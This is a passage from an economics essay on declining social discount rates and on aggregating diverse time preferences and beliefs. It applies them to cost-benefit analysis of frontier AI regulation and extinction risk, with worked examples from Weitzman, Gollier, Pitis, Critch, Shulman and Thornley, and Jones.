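This method is very sensitive to the lowest answers. The answers ranged from −3% to 27%, and if even one economist in 2,160 said −3%, averaging the raw discount factors would make £1 in 400 years worth at least £75 today. Weitzman's curve avoids this because a gamma distribution has no negative values. *Positively gamma discounting* (Freeman and Groom, 2014) refitted the curve using only the positive answers and found a whole-period rate of 2.41% over a century, compared with about 2.10% implied by the mean and standard deviation above.

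### The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

In 2004 the economist Christian Gollier pointed out that averaging future values instead of present values gives the opposite result. Suppose a project costs £50 today and will pay £1,000 in a century, and the interest rate is again either 1% or 7%. The £1,000 has an average present value of £184, so the project looks worthwhile. But the £50, if invested instead, would grow to £136 at 1% or about £54,800 at 7%. The average is about £27,500, far more than the £1,000 the project would pay, so the project looks like a bad investment.

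Averaging future values implies a discount rate that rises towards the highest possible rate, from 4.4% over ten years to 6.3% over a hundred. Both methods seem reasonable, but their rates differ most for distant benefits, where the choice between them is most important.

Gollier and Weitzman published a resolution together in 2010. Both averages treat a pound as equally valuable whichever interest rate prevails, but people who have earned 7% for a century will be far richer than people who have earned 1%. Suppose people plan their saving well, so that at either rate they would gain nothing by saving slightly more or less. A pound in 100 years then does e^(−1), or 37%, as much good as a pound today if the rate is 1%, and e^(−7), or 0.09%, as much if it is 7%. If a pound today does the same good in both cases, a pound in 100 years does about 400 times as much good in the poorer 1% case as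 in the 7% case.

With these weights, the expected future value of the £50 is

(0.368 × £136 + 0.00091 × £54,800) / (0.368 + 0.00091) ≈ £271

This is less than £1,000, so the project is worthwhile after all. The implied discount factor is 50/271, or 0.184, as before. If a pound today were more useful in one case than in the other, the weights in both calculations would change, but the two results would still match and the long-run rate would still fall towards the lowest possible rate.

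Both men later wrote *Should governments use a declining discount rate in project analysis?* with eleven other economists, including Arrow and Cropper. They called the arguments for a declining rate "compelling". Their argument requires growth to be uncertain and good or bad growth to persist from one year to the next.

### Uncertain growth and uncertain experts

The Ramsey rule turns uncertainty about growth into uncertainty about the discount rate. That rate declines with time only if the uncertainty lasts. In the example above, the rate was either 1% or 7% for the whole century. If a coin toss decided the rate every year, high and low years would largely cancel out, and the whole-period rate would be 3.96% over any number of years.

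Yearly fluctuations in growth lower the discount rate slightly, because people save more when their future income is uncertain. Freeman and Groom calculate that, with μ at 2 and Britain's fluctuations since 1948, the reduction is only 0.16 percentage points, and it is the same at every horizon.

AI could cause a lasting change in growth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that growth rises permanently to 20% a year, the low end of what Growiec and Prettner think full automation could bring, and a 90% chance that it stays at 1.5%. With δ at 0.5% and μ at 1.25, the Ramsey rates are 25.5% and about 2.4%. The forward rate starts at 4.7% but falls to 2.6% within ten years. This is because an extra pound would hardly matter to people made so rich by a boom, so the boom scenario adds almost nothing to the present value of later benefits. £1,000 in 50 years is worth £274 today. Putting the average growth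 forecast of 3.35% into the Ramsey rule would give only £96.

A planner may also be unsure which expert to believe. In *Discounting and divergence of opinion*, Jouini, Marin and Napp (2010) consider a planner advised by two groups. One recommends a discount rate of 3.5%, the British rate, and the other 1.4%, the rate in the Stern Review. A benefit of £1 million in 100 years is worth £32,000 today at the higher rate and about £250,000 at the lower one. The average of those two values implies a discount rate of 1.98%, which is lower than the average of the two rates, about 2.5%.

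The algebra is the same whether growth is uncertain or the experts are uncertain. In both cases the planner lacks a fact that will become known later, such as how fast the economy will grow or what return bonds will earn.

### A declining rate without uncertainty

A group can have a declining discount rate even if everybody knows exactly what will happen. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, imagine people who divide a known income every year so that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Impatient members take larger shares early and patient members take larger shares later. At each date, the group's rate of impatience is a weighted average of the members' rates, and the weights depend on how readily each person accepts changes in consumption. A patient member who insisted on perfectly steady consumption would have no influence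 on the group's rate.

Economists usually assume that people accept changes in consumption more readily as they get richer. As patient members' consumption grows, so does their weight, and the group's rate falls. If μ is 1 for everyone, each person's weight is their share of consumption. Suppose Dev and Ella, whose rates are about 1% and 11%, start with equal shares. Their joint rate is 5.8% at first. It falls to 2.2% after 20 years, when Dev has 87% of the consumption, and to 1.1% after 50 years. If people's tolerance for changes did not depend on how much they consumed, the weights and the joint rate would stay constant.

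Heal and Millner extend the result to a group that can save and invest, and find that its rate of impatience also approaches the lowest among its members. If all members have the same constant μ and their rates follow a gamma distribution, the group's rate declines along a hyperbola, as in Weitzman's formula.

The curves look alike, but here the rates differ because people's values differ, not because a fact is unknown. Heal and Millner say that calling someone's discount rate incorrect is like calling a preference for whisky over wine incorrect.

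*The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) defends letting patient people decide the long-run rate. It describes the very long run as a "dictatorship of the patient", but points out that impatient people have almost no interest in what happens then. They do have an interest in the cost, though. Ella would rather spend the money on herself now, and a low long-run rate commits some of it to benefits she hardly values.

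A planner can combine people's discount factors by taking their geometric mean instead of their ordinary average. *Decreasing Impatience* (Chambers, Echenique and Miller, 2021) shows that the geometric mean is the only rule that keeps a form of time consistency and meets some other standard conditions. With equal weights on discount rates of 1% and 7%, it gives a constant rate of 4%. However, these conditions require the planner to respect unanimity only about single payments, so a planner who uses the 4% rate can still reject a long project that everyone wants.

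### Combining forecasts and combining values

The wording of Weitzman's survey question made it unclear what respondents disagreed about. He asked for a "real interest rate", which might suggest a forecast of market returns, but he also mentioned climate change, which might lead people to think about what the present owes the future. Freeman and Groom argued in 2014 that these two readings call for different methods.

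If the answers express values, asking more economists measures their disagreement more accurately but does not reduce it. The planner then has some grounds for using Weitzman's declining curve, though the choice is still contentious. A planner could instead use the median economist's constant rate, as a majority vote might. Market theory also gives only limited support to Weitzman's equal weights. In Jouini and colleagues' model of a market between people who disagree about growth and patience, equal weights fit only in a special case where μ is 1 and everyone has the same pure time preference.

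If the answers are forecasts of the same future interest rate, each equals the true rate plus an error. The errors partly cancel, so the planner can be much more confident about the average than about any one answer. For n unbiased and independent forecasts, the whole-period rate is approximately

m − σ²t/(2n)

With Weitzman's figures and 2,160 independent forecasts, the discount rate over a century is only about 0.002 percentage points below the mean, so it barely declines with time.

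But economists use much of the same data, so their errors are probably correlated. Freeman and Groom therefore tried several assumptions, the most cautious being that the 2,160 answers contained only as much information as 12 independent forecasts. Under the formula for correlated experts given earlier, an average correlation of only about 0.08 would have this effect. The table compares the 12-forecast case with gamma discounting.

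| | Gamma discounting | 12 independent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Rate over 30 years, as a share of the short-term rate | 82% | 97% |
| Rate over 400 years, as a share of the short-term rate | 32% | 72% |
| Climate damage from a ton of carbon | $15.93 | $5.35 |
| Benefits of a London–Birmingham railway | £21.0 billion | £12.9 billion |
| Cost of closing nuclear plants, starting in 50 years | £13.4 billion | £4.9 billion |

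The choice of method therefore triples the estimated damage from carbon, although the survey answers are the same. With 12 independent forecasts, every present value that Freeman and Groom calculated is within 10% of the value at a constant 4% discount rate.

The reliability of this result depends on a correlation that nobody can measure, because Weitzman did not ask the economists how they reached their answers. If the correlation were as high as 0.5, the planner would still be very unsure of the true rate and would have good reason to use a much steeper curve.

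Treating forecasts as values also gives too much influence to whoever is most wrong. In the model by Jouini and colleagues, if everyone is equally patient, the long-run discount rate is that of the person most pessimistic about growth, even if that person's forecast is the least rational. A planner who wanted an accurate forecast would give such a person less weight. Most answers to a survey about discounting probably mix forecasts with values, since even someone who answers on ethical grounds has to assume something about growth. It is better to ask for growth forecasts separately, pool them as forecasts, and use the methods for combining values only on δ and the ethical part of μ.

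### Whether a government can keep to the schedule

A declining rate based on ignorance need not cause the reversals that troubled Dev and Ella's planner. Suppose a government can have either £100 in 40 years or £125 in 50 years (payoffs from an example by Freeman and Groom). The discount rates are again 1% and 7%, with equal weights.

| | £100 in year 40 | £125 in year 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Value today, average | £36.56 | £39.80 |
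| Value in year 30, at 1% | £90.48 | £102.34 |
| Value in year 30, at 7% | £49.66 | £30.82 |
| Value in year 30, average | £70.07 | £66.58 |

Today the government prefers the £125. If the two rates represent possible rates of growth, then by year 30 the government will have observed the economy long enough to know which rate is correct. It should then keep waiting for the £125 if the rate is 1% and take the £100 if the rate is 7%. Today's government would want this too, because a plan to decide once the rate is known is worth £40.95 today, more than either fixed choice. The government may change its mind in year 30, but only because it has learned the growth rate, and its original plan allowed for that change.

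If the two rates belong to a patient citizen and an impatient one, the government will not learn later that one rate is correct. In year 30 it gives the two rates equal weight again, so it now values the £100 more and abandons its plan.

A schedule based on growth is therefore time-consistent only if the government updates it. A ministry that issued the same declining schedule every year, however fast the economy had grown, would be time-inconsistent, like the government with two citizens. In year 30 it would discount as if future growth were as uncertain as it had been at the start, although much of that uncertainty had gone.

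A government might also lower δ itself for distant years. Some respondents to the 2026 British survey on discounting proposed this because they thought it acceptable for people to discount their own future well-being but not that of later generations. In Freeman and Groom's example, δ is 0.5% for 30 years and zero afterwards, while growth adds two percentage points to the discount rate throughout. The £125 is worth £39.58 today and the £100 is worth £38.67, so the government chooses the £125. Thirty years later, officials who apply 0.5% to their own generation value the £125 at about £76 and the £100 at about £78, so they prefer the £100 even though they have no new information.

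### What British data show

How steeply the rate should fall depends on how long periods of fast or slow growth last. HM Treasury based its existing schedule on about two centuries of US interest rates. For their 2026 review, Freeman and Groom recalculated the decline from British consumption per head between 1830 and 2025.

In data from 1948 to 2024, one year's growth barely predicts the next year's. The correlation is only 0.12, too small to distinguish from chance. A model in which growth is as persistent as it was over the last 50 years lowers the whole-period discount rate by just 0.02 percentage points over three centuries. Letting the economy switch between good and bad spells does not produce a decline either, as long as each spell eventually ends.

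The discount rate falls substantially only if the analyst allows for structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which of several growth rates will become permanent. British data give some reason to allow for it. Consumption per head grew by about 2.9% a year from 1976 to 2000 but by only 0.8% a year from 2001 to 2025, and nobody knows which period is the better guide to the next century. The table shows whole-period rates with δ at 0.5% and μ at 1.25.

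| Assumption about growth | 1 year | 30 years | 125 years | 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent from year to year | 2.70% | 2.70% | 2.70% | 2.70% |
| Some persistence from year to year | 2.73% | 2.71% | 2.71% | 2.71% |
| Permanent rate unknown, estimated from the last 50 years | 2.58% | 2.33% | 1.76% | 1.30% |
| Permanent rate unknown, based on breaks in growth since 1831 | 1.91% | 1.78% | 1.47% | 1.27% |
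| Permanent rate unknown, based on 16-year blocks since 1831 | 1.91% | 1.69% | 1.23% | 0.90% |

The last three rows depend on a judgement that past periods of growth could become permanent, and that judgement can be badly wrong. One version of the model treated the 2020 collapse in consumption as a possible permanent state of the economy, which produced implausibly negative long-run rates. Freeman and Groom excluded that year when they used the model for comparison.

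Freeman and Groom conclude that the rate should decline, but less steeply than it does now. They recommend lowering the forward rate by 0.5 percentage points after 30 years and by another 0.25 points after 75 years. If the rate starts at the 2% they recommend for risk-free benefits, it would average about 1.6% over 100 years. This decline roughly matches the growth forecasts in their survey. Of the 80 people who said whether the discount rate should vary with the length of a project, 80% said yes.

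Over still longer periods, small errors in the discount rate matter too much. Using the highest rather than the lowest of the three structural estimates in the table changes the present value of a benefit in 30 years by about a fifth, and that of a benefit in 300 years by a factor of more than three. An error of a quarter of a percentage point changes a present value by 37% over 125 years and by a factor of 12 over a thousand years.

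Freeman and Groom therefore recommend that analysts use a standard discount schedule only for the first 125 years and explicitly model the welfare of the people affected after that. This is a serious limit for policies against extinction, because nearly half the value of the future in the earlier example of a ten-year AI hazard came more than 125 years from now.

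## When people disagree about both risk and time

A declining schedule combines different views about discounting but takes the size of the danger as given. Voters may disagree about both. Suppose an AI policy would permanently remove a yearly extinction risk of h, and well-being stays at today's level for as long as society lasts. To someone with a pure time preference of δ, the future is worth 1/δ years of present well-being without the risk and 1/(δ + h) years with it. The policy is worth the difference:

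1/δ − 1/(δ + h) = h/(δ(δ + h))

### Four groups and one policy

Suppose there are four groups of equal size, one for each combination of high or low δ and high or low h. The last three columns are in years of present well-being.

| Group | δ | h | Future with the risk | Future without it | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, worried | 1% | 5% | 16.7 | 100 | 83.3 |
| Patient, unworried | 1% | 0.1% | 90.9 | 100 | 9.1 |
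| Impatient, worried | 4% | 5% | 11.1 | 25 | 13.9 |
| Impatient, unworried | 4% | 0.1% | 24.4 | 25 | 0.6 |

If the policy takes 15 years of well-being from everyone, three of the four groups vote against it. A planner who averages the groups' inputs gets a discount rate δ of 2.5% and a hazard rate h of 2.55%, values the policy at 20.2 years and adopts it. A planner who averages the four valuations gets 26.7 years and adopts it too.

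The vote goes the other way because it doesn't account for how much each group stands to gain or lose. The patient, worried group expects a net gain of 68.3 years, while the other three expect to lose 21.4 years between them. In principle, the first group could compensate the others and still be better off, but people can't transfer decades of well-being to one another.

The order in which an analyst averages matters as well.

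| Method | Value | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average δ, value the policy at each h, then average | 14.1 | Reject |
| Average δ and h, then value the policy | 20.2 | Adopt |
| Value the policy for each group, then average | 26.7 | Adopt |
| Average h, value the policy at each δ, then average | 40.8 | Adopt |

Averaging δ first lowers the value because it gives less weight to the patient groups' long future. Without the risk, the future is worth 62.5 years on average across the groups, but only 40 years at the average δ. Averaging h first raises the value because the first percentage point of risk reduces the future's worth the most. For a patient person, a risk of 1% a year cuts that worth from 100 years to 50, while raising the risk from 4% to 5% cuts it only from 20 to 16.7.

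Both extremes could easily arise in practice, through procedures that don't look like political choices. If a finance ministry fixes one δ and asks an agency to average a high-risk and a low-risk scenario, the result will be 14.1. If an expert panel publishes one pooled h and analysts test it at a low and a high discount rate, the result will be 40.8.

A planner who averages the inputs can even overrule a unanimous public. Suppose that half the population is patient and unworried, and the other half is impatient and worried. The first group values the policy at 9.1 years and the second at 13.9, so everyone rejects it if it requires a sacrifice of 15 years. The average δ and h have not changed, so the planner who uses them still values the policy at 20.2 years and adopts it.

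Averaging the valuations gives 11.5 here and agrees with the public, but then no single pair of δ and h explains the planner's decision. Jouini and colleagues found a similar problem when people disagree about growth and patience. Outside a few special cases, such as logarithmic utility, putting average values into the Ramsey rule gives the wrong discount rate for the group. The correct rate can even fall outside the range of rates implied by the members' own views.

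### Similar answers for different reasons

The patient, unworried group values the policy at 9.1 years and the impatient, worried group values it at 13.9 years. Both vote against it, the first because it thinks the risk is small and the second because it cares little about the future, despite thinking the risk is large. The first group would support the policy if evidence raised its h from 0.1% to 0.18%. The second would need an h of 6%, or a δ of 3.8% instead of 4%. If evidence doubled everyone's estimate of the risk, both groups would support the policy and it would pass by three to one.

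The two groups would react very differently to a temporary policy. If the protection lapsed after T years and the risk then returned, each group would keep only a share of the original value:

1 − e^(−δT)

A 20-year policy retains 18% of the permanent policy's value for the patient group and 55% for the impatient one, so their valuations fall to 1.6 and 7.6 years. An official who knew only that the two groups valued the permanent policy similarly would badly misjudge how much each values the temporary one.

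### Benefits that arrive on an uncertain date

Some of the difficulty remains even when everyone agrees about the risk. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) studies a single benefit that arrives at a random date. The group's members agree on the probabilities and the value of the benefit, and differ only in patience. A compromise discount rate works for single payments at known dates, but when the date is uncertain, a group that maximises expected discounted utility at a constant rate has to use one member's rate.

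The group can avoid this by averaging dates. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a benefit arrives today or in 100 years. For someone with a δ of 1%, that is as good as a certain benefit in 38.0 years. For someone with a δ of 4%, it is as good as one in 16.9 years, because almost all of its value comes from the chance of getting it today. With equal weights, the group treats the gamble as a certain benefit in 27.4 years. It then discounts at a rate r given by

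1/r = ½(1/0.01 + 1/0.04) = 62.5

so r is 1.6%, and the gamble is worth 64% of an immediate benefit. Delaying the gamble by ten years adds ten years to each person's equivalent date, so the group does not change its mind merely because time passes. Mu and colleagues prove that every rule with this stability that also respects unanimity and prefers larger and earlier benefits must average dates in this way.

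The group does have to give up expected utility. It is indifferent between the gamble and a certain benefit in 27.4 years. Now suppose someone first tosses another coin, and heads brings the benefit today whichever option the group has chosen. An expected-utility maximiser would still be indifferent, because the options differ only if this coin lands tails. But this group now prefers the certain date, because that option is now equivalent to waiting 11.5 years and the gamble to waiting 12.1 years.

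That drawback may be acceptable, since few individuals follow the standard theory here either. The theory predicts that people will always prefer receiving a benefit on a random date to receiving it on the average of the possible dates. In an experiment that Mu and colleagues cite, only 2.9% of participants chose the random date all five times. A more serious limit for AI policy is that the theorem requires agreed probabilities and a benefit that is certain to arrive eventually. The four groups disagree about the probabilities, and extinction could prevent the benefit from ever arriving.

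### People who are unsure how patient to be

People may also be unsure of their own discount rate. Ma (2025), in *Random Discounting and Assessment of Intertemporal Projects*, considers citizens who each assign probabilities to several discount factors. One approach turns each citizen's uncertainty into a valuation and requires the planner to follow the valuations when they all agree. The planner's discount factor for each date is then a weighted average of the citizens' factors.

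A second approach combines the citizens' probabilities first. Suppose one person assigns a probability of 80% to a δ of 1% and 20% to a δ of 4%, while another assigns 30% and 70%. A planner who averages these probabilities assigns 55% to the lower rate and 45% to the higher one. Removing a 5% yearly extinction risk is then worth 0.55 × 83.3 + 0.45 × 13.9, or about 52 years.

To test whether such averaging is legitimate, Ma imagines that each citizen draws a discount factor at random from their own list and uses it to pick the best project on a menu. If two projects tie, the citizen draws a second factor from a separate distribution to break the tie. The planner chooses in the same way. If every citizen picks a project at least half the time, the planner must too, and if every citizen picks it less than half the time, so must the planner. If citizens may break ties differently, the planner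 has to copy one citizen's probabilities. The proof adapts Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem about beliefs, with discount factors in place of states of the world and tie-breakers in place of utilities.

If everyone uses the same tie-breaker, and no citizen can affect how much another's answer counts, the planner must take a weighted average. Requiring a shared tie-breaker is a small demand, because few people care how they break ties. Avoiding the problem the same way for beliefs would require citizens to agree on how good each outcome is.

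Ma also allows for people's tendency to give small probabilities too much weight. In the paper's numerical example, a 1% chance of the lowest discount rate counts as about 9%. Applying this weighting to Weitzman's survey makes the social discount rate fall considerably faster. Many people would regard this tendency as a mistake, so it is doubtful whether a government should imitate it.

### A machine with several owners

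In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) applies the problem to AI systems that serve several people. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward for each action and learns to maximise the discounted total. The reward usually depends only on the current situation and action, which makes it Markovian. Pitis proves that a Markovian reward cannot always combine objectives with different discount factors if the system must also maximise expected utility, be indifferent between options when everyone it serves is indifferent, and keep to its plans.

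The paper's example is an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, but its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only 10% of its value for each day of delay. The agent adds the two objectives together.

| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 3.20 |
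| Play twice, then work | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up following the worst plan in the table.

The solution is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. After one day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 2.70, and playing for one more day first is worth 2.68, so the agent goes to work. This method makes the reward for playing depend on what has already happened, but the system needs to store only one extra number for each objective.

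Millner and Heal's time-consistent planner changes citizens' weights in the same way and faces the same objection about later generations. To answer this objection, Pitis suggests "historical discounting", which gradually returns the weights to what people want at the time. In one test, the owners slowly come to value playing one day in ten. A system that keeps none of the old weights plays for the first five days, and its plan scores 2.635 by the first day's standards. A system that never lets the old weights fade scores 3.200 but never plays again. One that keeps 95% of the old weights at each step plays once, works for 23 days and then plays every tenth day. It scores 3.163, so the owners gain flexibility while the score falls only about 1% below that of the system whose old weights never fade.

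A group deciding when to end a pause faces the same conflict between past and present preferences. In *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates*, Deng, Yu and Zhang (2023) look for stopping rules that no later decision-maker would want to change. In some of their examples, none of these rules is best from every starting point.

Pitis assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, so the method covers differences in patience but not in p or h.

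### Agreements that reward good predictions

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes how an efficient agreement works between parties with different beliefs. At every step, the agreement uses each party's own beliefs to evaluate that party's prospects. Like the earlier rule for forecasters, it also multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what has happened, so influence shifts towards whoever predicts better.

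Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore want to bet on the colour, though neither cares about it. No fixed pair of weights gives both of them 27.

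The same formula can include patience. Blume and Easley (2006) show in *The Market Organism* that each trader's effective weight in an efficient market is their starting weight multiplied by their discount factor for the time elapsed and by the probability they gave to what has happened. If the four groups made such an agreement and did not adopt the policy, their shares of influence would change as follows with each year that passed without a catastrophe.

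| Group | At the start | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, worried | 25% | 17.6% | 6.5% |
| Patient, unworried | 25% | 46.9% | 75.3% |
| Impatient, worried | 25% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Impatient, unworried | 25% | 25.8% | 16.8% |

If the policy first became available after 20 years, the weighted average of the groups' valuations would be about 20 years of well-being, still more than the 15 years the policy would sacrifice. After 50 years, the average would be 12.6 years, and the groups would reject the policy under their agreement even though none had changed its estimate of the risk.

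The result would be different if the policy had been in force from the start. Everyone thinks the policy removes the risk, so everyone would have predicted survival. Years without a catastrophe would shift influence towards patient people, but would not shift it from the worried to the unworried. Supporters of a safeguard should not lose influence just because nothing went wrong while it was in place.

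### When the losing side cannot pay

Critch gives the example of Alice, who is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow, and Bob, who is 80% sure that they won't. They might agree that their machine will give Alice's values priority if the horsemen come and Bob's if they don't. But if the horsemen ended the world, there would be nothing left for Alice to control. People who fear extinction from AI face the same problem, because nobody could compensate them if they were right.

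They can still bargain for something earlier. Someone with an h of 5% expects only a 37% chance that society will survive for 20 years, while someone with an h of 0.1% expects 98%. Influence in year 20 is therefore worth much less to the first person. Both could gain if the worried side controlled policy at first and the unworried side controlled it later. This arrangement would work well if the danger were concentrated in the next few years. But if the danger lasted, people born later, who never agreed to the exchange, would inherit a government in which the worried side had little say.

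Warning signs that arrive before a catastrophe work better because there are still decisions left to make. Suppose the worried side gives a 30% chance to some serious AI accident within five years, the unworried side gives it 3%, and they start with equal influence. An accident in that period would raise the worried side's share of influence to 91%, while five years without one would lower it only to 42%.

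In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* AI reached that standard in July 2025. If the two groups had started with equal weights, Critch's rule would then give the superforecasters 21% of the influence and the domain experts, who were more worried about AI, 79%.

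The experts also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the actual results on three other AI benchmarks. Multiplying all four ratios would give the experts about 65 times the superforecasters' weight, but this greatly overstates the evidence because all four results reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions. The superforecasters, for example, predicted the cost of green hydrogen more accurately. Critch's rule would count that too, just as it counts the colour of the cake, although hydrogen prices have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, so predicting benchmarks well is weak evidence that someone is right about extinction.

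The agreement also gives the better forecaster more power over values. A party that correctly predicted an AI accident, for example, would gain influence over δ and everything else the agreement covered. Both parties accept this beforehand because each expects its own forecasts to prove better, so their agreement could be criticized as spurious unanimity. Pitis objects on practical grounds that a closely related scheme serves people badly when the system has better information than they do.

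Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have no wish to revise their own. This is unrealistic when AI companies hold unpublished evidence, and the parties may also gain by misreporting their beliefs. The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights, and a rule that served only one party would satisfy it.

A legislature could use the idea more narrowly by writing licences that become stricter if named warning signs appear. Worried members would expect the signs to appear and unworried members would not, so both might accept the same law. But *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) points out that such contracts succeed only if the parties still uphold them after the bets have been settled. A developer facing stricter rules would have good reason to deny that a warning sign had appeared, so the law would need to define each sign precisely and name an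 independent body to decide whether it had appeared.

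## What beliefs and discount rates do to a cost-benefit analysis of frontier AI

A legislature that wrote warning signs into a licence would still have to decide whether the licence was worth its cost. An analyst can start without knowing p by calculating how much a rule would have to reduce the risk to pay for itself, then considering whether a reduction that large is believable.

### The break-even cut in risk

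Suppose a rule costs the United States $100 billion, and an AI catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans. The rule breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by

cost / (population × value of a statistical life)

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) has set the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million since March 2026. At that value, the lives of the whole population are worth about $4,800 trillion, so the break-even cut is 0.0021 percentage points, or 1 in 48,000. The previous year's value, $13.7 million, gives 1 in 47,000. If the catastrophe would kill only a tenth of the population, the break-even cut is ten times as large, about 1 in 4,800.

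A rule that halves the risk of losing everyone is therefore worthwhile if p is above about 0.004%. Ada's threshold for a licence that halved the risk was nearly 4%, about a thousand times higher. The thresholds differ because Ada's licence took away 2% of everything she valued in a good future, whereas $100 billion is about $294 per American, or 0.002% of $14.2 million. Much of the argument about whether p is high enough to justify regulation is about which of these two estimates of the cost is closer to the truth.

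### When the discount rate matters

If the deaths would come ten years from now, the analyst has to discount them. The table shows the value today of halving p, at two rates US agencies have commonly used.

| p without the rule | Value at 3% | Value at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $18 billion | $12 billion |
| 0.01% | $180 billion | $123 billion |
| 0.1% | $1.8 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 1% | $18 trillion | $12 trillion |
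| 10% | $180 trillion | $123 trillion |

Raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% divides the benefit by about 1.5, while survey forecasts of p differ by factors of hundreds or more. At a cost of $100 billion, the choice between these two rates changes the decision only for someone whose p is between 0.0056% and 0.0081%.

That narrow band moves if the rule is less effective. If the rule removes only 1% of the risk instead of half, the discount rate determines whether it passes for anyone whose p is between 0.28% and 0.41%. The superforecasters' median for extinction in the 2022 tournament was 0.38%, which is inside that range. If that forecast had been for the next decade, the rule would pass at a 3% discount rate and fail at 7%.

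The Department of Transportation raises the value of a statistical life as real incomes grow, and analysts valuing future deaths should do the same. If incomes grow by 1.5% a year, this adjustment lowers the effective discount rate on lives from 3% to about 1.5%. It gives distant deaths more weight but doesn't affect the ratio between the two columns, which grows with time and reaches 6.7 for deaths 50 years away.

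Discounting matters far more if people not yet born also count. Suppose a policy prevents an extinction that would otherwise be certain to happen ten years from now, that people now alive would on average live 30 years beyond that date if it were prevented, and that population and well-being stay constant. The next table gives the policy's value in years of present well-being.

| δ | People now alive | Everyone, including later generations |
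|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14.7 | 24.7 |
| 1% | 23.5 | 90.5 |
| 0.5% | 26.5 | 190 |
| 0.1% | 29.3 | 990 |

Lowering the discount rate δ from 3% to 0.1% doubles the policy's value if only people now alive count, and multiplies it by 40 if future people count too. Two legislators who both consider only people now alive can therefore set δ aside and debate p, how likely the danger is. If they both count future people as well, they may disagree more about δ than about p.

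### Counting only people now alive

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. They estimate that a US programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, including up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They assume the programme would lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

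With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, that lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points and prevents 181,500 American deaths on average. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range at the time, preventing those deaths is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley suppose that the country pays all the costs at the start and gets the benefit only at the end of the decade. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion, and about $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive.

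Their preferred assumptions raise the benefit twelvefold, to about $8 trillion, which is more than 20 times the cost. Most of the increase comes from the belief that the programme would lower the risk by 0.5 points instead of 0.1, which multiplies the benefit by five. A higher value of life multiplies it by 1.7, and a 3% discount rate multiplies it by about 1.5.

The weak point is the estimate that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley imagine a huge set of worlds that fit everything we know about our own, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That seems modest beside their estimate of the total risk, about 1.85% per decade, but it is still a judgement. Even if the programme as a whole is worth 1.6 times its cost, some parts of it may cost more than they are worth.

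A cost-benefit analysis can still take some account of future people by counting what citizens are willing to pay to protect later generations, just as it counts what they would pay for their own safety. An average of $5 a year from each American would provide $1.65 billion a year for refuges from which survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild. But people's concern for the long-term future is easy to shift. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents thought extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they also asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

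### How much of its output a country should spend

Jones also leaves future generations out of the main calculation, and asks what share of output a country should spend on safety each year. In drafts from January and March 2025, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction ten years ahead, at most half of which spending can eliminate. Spending a whole year's output on safety would eliminate half of that removable part, lowering the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Jones also assumes that a life is worth $10 million, that μ is 2, and that people discount the future by about 1% a year.

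The best policy in this model is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, or 29.5% if future people are given modest weight. Jones also ran ten million simulations that varied the size of the risk, the value of life and the effect of the spending. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

These percentages look too high by Jones's own figures. Eliminating all of the removable risk is worth about 60% of one year's output, but spending 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's output. The equations appear to compare the benefit with one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten. If all ten years of spending are counted, the best amount at a 1% risk is zero, and spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%. At a 10% risk, the best amount is again 15.8% a year. Jones's simpler estimate of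 about 5% of output a year does not have this problem.

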